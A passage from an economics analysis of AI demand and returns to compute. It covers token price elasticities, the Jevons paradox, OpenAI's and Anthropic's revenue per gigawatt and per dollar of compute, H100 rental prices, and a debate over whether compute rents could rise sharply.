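|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 6% of the original | 0.56 times |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 times |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 12% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 5 | 0.8 | 63% | 6.3 times |

If nothing else changes, revenue grows in proportion to output (an exponent of 1) only if buyers will take any additional amount at the current price, which no finite elasticity of demand allows. Even an exponent of 0.8 needs an elasticity of 5, which would be a very strong response to price. When elasticity is below 1, selling more AI reduces revenue.

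The same threshold appears in the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Similarly, AI models that need less compute per answer could increase total demand for compute. Suppose the compute needed per answer halves, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is e, buyers then want 2^e times as many answers, so total compute use is multiplied by 2^(e − 1). It rises by 7% if e is 1.1, doubles if e is 2, and falls by 13% if e is 0.8.

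The paradox therefore requires an elasticity above 1. Growth in token use alone doesn't show that the elasticity is that high, since people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper.

Even when the Jevons paradox holds, it may support little growth in compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient and the price elasticity of demand is e, compute can grow by a factor of g^(e − 1) before revenue per unit of compute falls below its original level. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, compute could double at an elasticity of 1.1 or grow a thousandfold at an elasticity of 2.

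### Estimates of the elasticity

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers over 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

This comparison probably understates how buyers respond to a price cut, because expensive models tend to be better and people use them for that reason. Aubakirova and colleagues don't try to establish causes, but they see some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers ran on longer inputs and for more iterations.

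Demirer and colleagues addressed the quality problem by comparing prices for the same model, since many companies host the same open models on OpenRouter at different and changing prices. Without controlling for the model, the estimated elasticity was 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also controls for lasting differences between hosts and anything that affects a model's popularity on a given day. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. These estimates come only from open models on OpenRouter, although the study uses data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for other questions. Some of the response may be automatic, because OpenRouter's software chooses hosts for customers partly by price.

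The elasticity of 1.11 is for one host, whose sales can rise because developers switch to it from more expensive hosts without using any more AI. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, and that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run.

Cutting one product's price could raise its use by a much larger percentage than cutting every product's price would raise total use. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis (Lisk, 2026), grouped models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models or its low-cost models. The average elasticity for a product was 0.78, or 1.10 when Lisk assumed that OpenRouter served two thirds of the relevant market instead of half. Lisk's equations imply that if all prices on OpenRouter fell by 1%, total use would rise by only about 0.1%, so nearly all of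 the response to a single product's price would come from buyers switching between products. The 0.1% figure is an extrapolation, though, because the estimates leave out week-to-week changes that affected every product, and those changes are what would show how total demand responds.

Lisk also found that buyers rarely switch between open and proprietary models. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that open models cost about 90% less than proprietary models with similar benchmark scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Either the benchmarks don't measure something buyers care about, or a 90% discount is not enough to make most of them switch.

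### A large discount

Most of these estimates rely on small price changes, but OpenAI offered much larger ones in the summer of 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, the Terra and Luna models were half price on OpenRouter from July 27 to August 14. Combined with OpenAI's own price cuts on July 30, the discount made Terra 60% cheaper and Luna 90% cheaper. Sol's price stayed the same, so it can serve as a control.

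| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens compared with before | Spending compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times |
| Sol | none | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

After allowing for the small rise in Sol's use, these figures imply elasticities of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. Customers spent more on both models even though each token cost far less.

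Again, much of this may be switching from other models. Terra and Luna gained 7.1 percentage points of all tokens on the platform, and OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the gain came from other labs. But shares add up to 100%, so other labs would have lost share even if every discounted token had been new use. Use of their models rose slightly overall, and the data don't show how much it would have risen without the discount.

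The models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, and new models usually gain users anyway. But use of Sol, which launched on the same day as they did, hardly grew, which suggests that price caused most of the jump. When the discount ended, Terra and Luna doubled in price, yet customers used 38% more tokens a day over the next six days than during the discount. The discount may have attracted some large customers who then stayed, or use may have been growing for other reasons.

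### Why the long-run response may be larger

A developer can switch to a cheaper host in minutes, but a company may need months to build AI into a product. Demirer and colleagues note that estimates based on day-to-day price changes would miss this slower response, so the Jevons paradox could still appear over several years. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of an economics workshop, reports that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. If so, a lower token price may matter little to a firm that hasn't yet paid those costs and much more to one that has.

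Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model one reason demand might respond more strongly to price. When tokens get cheaper, the firms in their model redesign their AI agents to reason for longer, remember more and use more tools, so each job takes more tokens. Their simulation gives an elasticity of 1.42, at which ten times the output would bring in about twice the revenue. This number follows from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it in a real market.

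Ordinary computers offer a rough long-run comparison. The returns exponents estimated for them earlier, between 0 and 0.5, correspond to price elasticities between 1 and 2. A long-run elasticity above 2 for AI would mean that buyers respond more strongly to falling AI prices than these estimates imply they did to falling computer prices.

### What price cuts can explain

If the elasticity is near 1, price cuts can't account for most of the growth in AI revenue. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew about ninefold between 2023 and 2025. At an elasticity of 1.1, even a thousandfold fall in price would only double spending. Better models and new users would have to account for the remaining 4.5-fold increase.

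This conclusion is sensitive to the elasticity because the price fell so much. At an elasticity of 1.32, which is within the margin of error of the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, a thousandfold fall in price would produce the whole ninefold increase. The price fall is less likely to explain the whole increase because the elasticity for the whole market should be lower than for a single host, at least in the short run, and because the thousandfold decline applies to GPT-4-class models, which many buyers had stopped using by the end of it.

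The prices that buyers paid fell much less. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price on OpenRouter in 2025, weighted by use, stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, with no lasting decline. Meanwhile, buyers moved to better models. The median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on a combined index of eight benchmarks in January and 0.44 by the end of the year.

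Weekly tokens in Lisk's data tripled between August 2025 and February 2026 at these stable prices. If the average token cost about the same throughout, falling prices can't explain the increase. The demand curve must have shifted, as better models made each token more useful and more people started using AI.

Price still matters, because a company that upgrades at $1 per million tokens is often buying something that cost $10 a year earlier. We can describe the same technical progress as a better model at the same price or the same model at a lower price. Either way, it raises A and doesn't show that returns to compute alone are constant.

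Buyers also didn't move most of their usage to the best models. In December 2025, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, when the best model scored above 0.7. The models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic found that capabilities seemed to matter more than cost to the businesses using its models, and that the most common tasks tended to be the more expensive ones. But these businesses had already chosen a relatively expensive supplier.

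New models don't always bring new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its use on OpenRouter grew by about as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less capable but fast and cheap, and its launch seemed to expand total use. Most launches hardly changed the upward trend in total tokens, so much of the growth probably came from developers gradually finding more uses and customers rather than from any single model.

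### Buyers trade down in 2026

The average price had been stable, but it fell in 2026. YipitData reports a drop of about 15% on OpenRouter in the first three months of the year, as companies cut prices and developers moved to cheaper models. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a larger decline of 41% among American businesses that use Ramp, a corporate spending platform. They paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September.

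Ramp's chief economist attributed this to price cuts and to customers choosing simpler models. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Some companies had begun to set cheaper models as the default for their employees. Prices rose when Anthropic and OpenAI launched new top models, but then gradually fell again.

When the price falls 41%, buyers have to use 69% more tokens to keep spending constant. At an elasticity of 1.1, they would use about 78% more and spend about 5% more. But in August, the top 1% of firms, which provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% while prices were falling. One month is too short to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, AI companies would need new customers or more valuable uses to keep revenue growing.

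## Has AI companies' revenue kept pace with their compute?

Price elasticities measure how demand for AI responds to price. Company revenue reflects everything that affects demand, including price cuts, better models, new customers and more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed enough to compare their revenue with their compute, but whether revenue has kept pace differs between the two companies and depends on how compute is measured.

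### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

Friar gives OpenAI's data center capacity and revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) for each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the capacity into H100-equivalents, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about which ones OpenAI used.

| End of year | Capacity | H100-equivalents | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt | Run rate per H100-equivalent |
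|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion | about $12,000 |

Revenue kept pace with compute measured in gigawatts. Capacity grew 9.5-fold and revenue tenfold, which gives a returns exponent of ln(10) / ln(9.5), or about 1.02. Measured in H100-equivalents, compute grew 17-fold, so the exponent is 0.81 and revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 41%.

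Power and H100-equivalents give different exponents because newer chips do more computation per watt. By these estimates, a gigawatt ran about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025. If the new chips' real performance improved less than their peak speed, the exponent for H100-equivalents should be closer to 1. The exponent for power is also sensitive to rounding. A figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which could put the exponent anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.1.

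Financing also depends on the cost of the chips. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Two years at that rate would cut the cost of an H100-equivalent by 41%, the same as the fall in revenue per unit. If OpenAI's costs followed this trend, it earned about as much per dollar of hardware in 2025 as in 2023, even though it earned much less per operation.

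Better models also raised revenue, so the exponent for compute alone must be lower than 0.81. It would be 0.66 if better models raised the revenue from a given amount of compute by 25% a year, and 0.32 if they doubled it every year.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's revenue grew unevenly in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. OpenAI launched new models in July, and its revenue from business customers rose 32% that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. But in December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported that the run rate was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says its revenue is "rapidly growing".

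The best guide to OpenAI's current capacity is a set of outside forecasts, cited by Epoch AI, that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects this to be about four times as many H100-equivalents as a year earlier, which would be 6.8 million for OpenAI.

If these forecasts are right, OpenAI earns $8 billion to $10 billion a year per gigawatt, slightly less than before. Revenue per H100-equivalent has fallen to about $7,400, and the exponent since the end of 2025 is about 0.66. However, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both companies were looking for 20-to-30-megawatt sites because gigawatt-scale projects were lagging. If OpenAI has reached only 4 gigawatts, its revenue per gigawatt has risen to $12.5 billion.

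The flat run rate is weak evidence that revenue is falling behind compute. At the forecast pace, capacity would grow by nearly 20% in two months, so revenue per gigawatt would fall by about 16% if revenue stayed flat. But OpenAI's revenue had jumped by about half in the third quarter, and a new model could produce another jump.

OpenAI's revenue has stayed below its spending on compute. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the run rate, its revenue will be about $35 billion, or 70 cents per dollar of compute. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its run rate at $13 billion in August 2025, so revenue that year was roughly 80 cents per dollar of compute. Some of this compute serves the hundreds of millions of people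 who use ChatGPT without paying.

### Anthropic's revenue and compute costs

Anthropic published its accounts on October 26 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. The company tracks its ratio of revenue to compute costs and wants to keep improving it, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

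Most of the quarterly figures come from several reports on the filing and its amendments. Parekh's *AI* (2026) covers 2025 and growth up to the second quarter of 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) cover the third quarter. Some of the figures below are calculated from the growth rates in these reports.

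| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure costs | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | $0.94 billion | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | $1.39 billion | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $1.72 |

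Between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compute costs grew about sixfold and revenue grew 31-fold. Revenue therefore grew roughly as compute costs raised to the power 1.9, far above the exponent of 1 that constant returns would give. Running more copies of the same models is very unlikely to have caused this, because customers don't usually pay more for each answer when more answers are available. Better models are a more likely cause, especially the coding agents that became popular around the end of 2025.

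Much of the growth came from existing customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports net revenue retention of about 900%, so customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

The ratio then fell in the third quarter of 2026, when compute costs rose 77% and revenue rose 47%. The exponent for that quarter alone is 0.67. Anthropic added $3.14 of revenue for each dollar it added to its compute costs in the second quarter, but only $1.26 in the third. These figures are not true marginal returns, since the models and customers also changed between quarters, but they show how far revenue per added dollar of compute can differ from the average, which still looks healthy.

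### Why Anthropic's ratio fell

Anthropic attributes the fall to the price of compute. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. A premium of about 50% would explain the whole decline in revenue per dollar. But Anthropic was probably already buying short-term compute in the second quarter, because its deals with SpaceX began in May, and in that case the premium would have to be more than 50%.

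A higher price for compute is different from a lower return on each operation, but it affects the financing loop similarly because each dollar of revenue buys less compute. The higher price could be temporary, since Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open. Its willingness to pay a premium suggests that it still had valuable uses for more compute, and data on chip rents can help test whether it did.

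Prices and competition also had some effect. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without that loss, revenue per dollar of compute would have been $1.78 instead of $1.72.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slower growth partly on a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. He thinks users disliked several of Anthropic's releases, while OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

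Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence that the added compute failed to pay for itself. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes donation charges and stock-based pay, still fell from 19% to 15%.

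### Operating and contracted capacity

Anthropic's physical compute is less certain than its costs. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and 22V Research (2026) puts it at about 2 gigawatts. Anthropic's revenue run rate at the time was $9 billion, or $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion per gigawatt, well below OpenAI's $10.5 billion.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 equalled $68 billion a year. Even if it already had the 6 gigawatts in the highest year-end forecast, it would have been earning about $11 billion a year per gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt therefore probably rose by at least 75% in nine months, even though revenue per dollar fell at the end of that period.

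Much larger capacity figures appear in the news, but most describe data centers that companies have yet to build. This capacity should be left out of any ratio of revenue to compute until it is running. In a statement published by the Singaporean investment fund GIC, Anthropic listed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and 5 more from Google and Broadcom. 22V Research adds up Anthropic's deals and expects more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another site, still under construction, will give OpenAI 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, three times as many as it used in total at the end of 2025.

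Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, also reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The company spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year.

By November 10, Anthropic had committed to spending a total of $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, through 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of the total a week earlier, about $214 billion could be canceled or depended on conditions such as a supplier's ability to raise money. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that nearly all of these uncertain payments fall after September 2027.

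Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. To earn $1.72 for each of those dollars, as it did in the third quarter, it would need about $120 billion of revenue.

Cape Fear Advisors calculates two revenue scenarios for those 12 months. If revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, it reaches $194 billion, or $2.74 per dollar of payments. If the growth rate keeps shrinking as fast as it did in the third quarter, revenue is $82 billion, or $1.16 per dollar. These ratios are approximate because payments don't exactly match accounting costs and Anthropic could buy more short-term compute.

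### Different ways of counting revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models through cloud platforms such as Microsoft's Azure. OpenAI counts only its share of these sales as revenue, while Anthropic counts everything the customer pays (You and Bye). If a customer spends $100 through a cloud provider that keeps $30, OpenAI would report $70 and Anthropic would report $100.

In September 2026, news outlets widely reported a revenue run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios later reported that this was about $20 billion higher than OpenAI's usual method would give, because it counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. With 5 to 6 gigawatts each, OpenAI would earn $12 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic would earn $11 billion to $14 billion. The apparent gap between the two companies in late 2026 may therefore be mostly due to different accounting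 methods.

The physical measures of compute also leave out the chips on which cloud providers run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI estimates that including them would raise each company's compute by roughly 25%, and OpenAI's by 50% at most. Both companies therefore earn less per unit of compute than the figures above suggest. The trend would be the same if the cloud providers' share of the compute stayed constant, but worse than the figures show if that share grew.

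One company can also raise its ratio by taking customers from the other, and adding the two together avoids this problem. At the end of 2025, they had a combined run rate of about $30 billion and about 3.3 gigawatts of capacity, or $9 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's latest run rate and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue add up to about $118 billion a year. With 10 to 12 gigawatts of capacity, that is $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt.

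The two companies' combined revenue per H100-equivalent was about $11,100 at the end of 2025 and would be about $10,900 now if both companies quadrupled their compute. This nearly constant ratio is the best evidence in their accounts for constant returns, but it depends on forecasts of capacity and covers a year in which the models improved a great deal.

OpenAI and Anthropic together don't represent the whole industry, since they probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to running other companies' models or selecting the posts and advertisements people saw on social media, and it could earn more or less per unit than OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute.

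### Research, delays and the direction of cause

Moving chips from research to serving customers also changes these ratios. If a company raised the share of its compute that serves customers from 40% to 60%, its revenue per unit of total compute would rise by half, even if revenue per chip serving customers stayed the same. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced reinforcement learning over safety concerns. If it used the idle chips to serve customers, that alone could have raised its revenue per gigawatt.

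Run rates are sensitive to timing. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was only $4.6 billion. Dividing the full year's revenue by year-end capacity would give about half the revenue per unit of compute that the run rate gives.

Revenue also arrives later than the compute that made it possible. Developers train a model for months before they can sell it, and customers take time to find uses for it. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving now.

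While compute grows at a steady rate, a constant delay makes the ratio look too low but doesn't affect its trend. But when compute growth slows, revenue from earlier investments keeps coming in and the ratio rises. A company's returns could then appear to improve just as its new compute was becoming less useful.

It is harder to establish whether compute growth drives revenue growth or the reverse. Friar argues that OpenAI's revenue followed its available compute, and that more compute would have brought in customers faster. That is plausible if OpenAI had to turn customers away or limit their use. But she also writes that capacity sometimes exceeds usage and sometimes falls short of it.

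At Anthropic, demand seems to have risen before compute spending in 2026. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter, and compute costs rose by 77% in the third. The company says it buys short-term compute when demand is high.

If revenue determines how much compute a company buys, a constant ratio of revenue to compute is little evidence about the returns to adding compute. Suppose a company accurately forecasts its revenue and always spends half of it on compute. It will then earn $2 a year for every dollar it spends on compute, regardless of how much revenue its last chip added. OpenAI's steady $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt could partly reflect this kind of planning.

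Construction delays would make a better test. When a data center opens late because of a missing transformer, the company has less compute for a reason unrelated to demand. Any revenue it loses as a result is an estimate of what the missing compute was worth. To measure this loss, researchers would need monthly figures for operating capacity, revenue and the share of compute serving customers.

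## What do chip rental prices say about the value of the next unit?

A company that needs more compute before its next data center is ready can rent chips by the hour. The rent is the nearest available measure of marginal output, while company accounts show only average output. Customers rent an extra hour only if they expect it to be worth at least the price. If owners adjust the rent until all their chips are busy, it settles at what the last customer thinks one more hour is worth.

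The chip has to stay the same, since newer chips do more work per hour. Nvidia's H100 has rental records going back to 2023. But the models running on it have improved, so its rent still mixes two effects. In the formula output = A × compute^b, the rent corresponds to marginal output:

rent = b × A × compute^(b − 1)

If b is below 1, adding compute pushes the rent down. Better models and new customers push it up by raising A.

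### H100 rents since 2023

The early prices in the table come from Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, and from *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives the prices of one-year contracts. Crosley's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (2025) quotes an index from the data company Silicon Data. The last three figures come from LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

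| When | Measure | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 2023 | Typical price (Latent Space) | over $4.70 |
| Second half of 2023 | Mix of spot and contract prices (SemiAnalysis) | $6.62 |
| Early 2024 | Typical price (Latent Space) | about $2.85 |
| September 2024 | Silicon Data index | $3.06 |
| June 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.36 |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 |
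| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| May 25, 2026 | Ornn, a compute trading platform | $2.94 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 |
| October 16, 2026 | Index of completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 |

The rent had fallen to $1.70 an hour, almost the break-even price for the chip's owner. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* calculated that a company buying H100s to rent out would lose money over five years if it charged less than $1.65 an hour.

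The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% in five months, although most of the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, did the same work for less. At the usual 30% yearly gain in cost-effectiveness, an old chip's rent would fall by about 23% a year. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand from coding agents, open models, and image and video generators. But supply also contributed, because memory prices had soared, server makers had raised their own prices by even more, and some operators had delayed or abandoned new clusters. Such a shortage raises the rent of existing chips even if nobody finds a more valuable use for them.

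Cheaper hardware could explain most of the decline since 2023. At a decline of 23% a year, rents of $4.70 and $6.62 would fall to about $2.14 and $3.01 after three years, and H100 rents in autumn 2026 were between $2.74 and $3.28. Relative to the cost of hardware, an hour of computing was therefore worth about as much as in 2023, though its value per operation had fallen by roughly half. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2023 to 2025 are consistent with this. They imply a returns exponent of just under 0.8 for rental value, including the benefit of better models.

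Newer chips rent for more. On September 7, when an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, Ornn put the H200 at $4.56 and the Blackwell B200 at $6.75. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, so customers were paying 39% more for memory that a count in H100-equivalents doesn't measure.

### Why published rents disagree

In mid-October, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53, 29% above the $2.74 in the index of completed rentals. The advertised figure came from 36 listings and doesn't show how many chips customers rented at those prices. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly because they cover different data and dates. Indexes of actual rentals can also differ from each other. The index that was at $2.74 in October was at about $2.62 a month earlier, nine days after Ornn reported $3.28. Some of that gap may be due to volatility, since Ornn's H100 price had moved between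 the mid-$2 range and over $3 within a month.

Advertised prices are a poor guide to the value of the next unit. SemiAnalysis says that cloud companies set a fixed price for on-demand chips and rarely change it, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price goes up. In early 2026, on-demand chips of every type had sold out, so some customers would have paid more than the listed price for another hour. Prices for spot rentals, which the provider can usually interrupt, adjust faster. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

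Most rentals are made under private contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis surveys over 100 buyers and sellers to estimate the prices of these contracts, and considers one-year contracts the most sensitive to a shortage. Smaller companies use one-year contracts, and large buyers turn to them when their own capacity runs short. AI labs sign most of the four- and five-year contracts. The prices of these longer contracts reflect what a lab expects compute to be worth over several years, so they can stay high through a temporary glut or low through a temporary shortage.

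Large clusters that are available soon have the highest rental prices. In August, SemiAnalysis put their price at up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). The deal reportedly covers 110,000 Blackwell chips, so the price is about $11.50 per chip-hour, or close to $50 billion a year per gigawatt.

These rents are several times the $10 billion to $12 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn per gigawatt. With an exponent of 1 or less, the next gigawatt can't be worth more than the average one, so the renters must expect to use it differently. Much of the average gigawatt goes to research or to users who don't pay. SemiAnalysis estimates that a gigawatt of new Blackwell chips could earn over $100 billion a year if it served only paying customers. That estimate assumes enough customers would buy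 the output at current prices, which is the point in dispute. A renter might also accept a loss now to train a better model or keep customers from leaving.

### Token supply and demand

If demand for AI keeps outgrowing the supply of chips, rental prices should keep rising. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while proxies for token demand grow about tenfold.

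To estimate supply, Epoch AI imagined all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 running one open model, Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculated how long the model would take to read each prompt, which is limited mainly by computing speed, and to write the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory speed. It then adjusted the results to fit 111 real test runs of a similar model. The chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests. Their total memory speed grows 4.1-fold a year and their total computing speed 3.4-fold, so computing speed limits capacity in the long run.

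On the demand side, the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has an estimate of the total for all providers. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as employees at Meta or Apple, they would together want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips would have difficulty supplying the upper end of that range if each request included a very long prompt.

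Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The token counts don't show how large the models were or how long the requests were, and prices changed while the counts grew. The comparison also leaves out efficiency gains, which let small models do work that once needed large ones.

The counts are also a weak measure of demand because they cover only tokens that companies served. Companies served ten times as many tokens with 3.4 times the capacity, so each unit of capacity produced about three times as many, thanks to smaller models, better software or fuller use of the chips. The tenfold growth therefore doesn't by itself imply a shortage. Epoch AI finds that the chips in its estimate could have handled all the world's tokens if requests were short or medium in length.

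If demand at a constant price outgrew supply by a factor of 2.9 a year and the price elasticity was 1.1, token prices would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year to balance the two. The average price that American businesses paid instead fell by 41% between March and September 2026, which suggests that efficiency gains more than closed the gap between demand and supply. Epoch AI itself predicts only that tokens from large models will become more expensive. In June, Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) described something like this, with flagship models costing far more to use while the rent for some compute was falling.

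### Patel's case for much higher rents

In July 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that compute could become ten or more times as expensive. He pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in a year, while AI labs' compute had only tripled. If both trends continued, the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from higher profit margins, a larger share of compute serving customers, or more expensive compute.

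Patel thinks the first two can't contribute enough, which leaves the price of compute. He puts Anthropic's margin on running its Fable model above 80%. Cutting costs from 20% to 6% of revenue would account for the whole factor of 3.3, but it would mean a margin of 94%, which he finds hard to believe. Labs also don't want to take chips away from research, since they expect today's models to look poor within a year.

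This arithmetic rests on the claim that better models earn more from the same chip. Patel argues that if an H100 could run an AI as capable as a human software engineer, then at engineers' current pay the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, or about $28.50 an hour. He calls this 15 times the spot price, which implies a spot price of about $1.90 an hour. The $28.50 figure is about ten times the mid-October price of $2.74.

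How much each chip would earn depends on how many chips one AI engineer needs. If an AI engineer needed ten H100s, each would earn $25,000 a year, about what an H100 already rented for in October.

Patel expects rents to stay high only until chipmakers can expand production fast enough, and then compute to become cheap again. He acknowledges that similar predictions have failed before. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Ehrlich lost because people found new supplies and substitutes. Patel thinks compute is different because its supply responds more slowly and it has fewer substitutes.

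### Would an AI engineer keep an engineer's pay?

Millions of additional engineers might drive down the value of each one. Patel compares this worry to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because a larger workforce can specialize and invent more. If AI workers had the same effect, each could remain about as valuable as an engineer is now. He concedes that the AI workforce might grow too quickly for this to hold.

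Readers who replied to Patel objected that AI workers, unlike immigrants, add no consumers. Erdil and Besiroglu raised the same difficulty about replication. Companies can also copy AI workers almost instantly, whereas people take years to move into new kinds of work. One reader pointed out that $250,000 partly reflects the cost of living in the United States and limits on immigration, neither of which applies to a chip.

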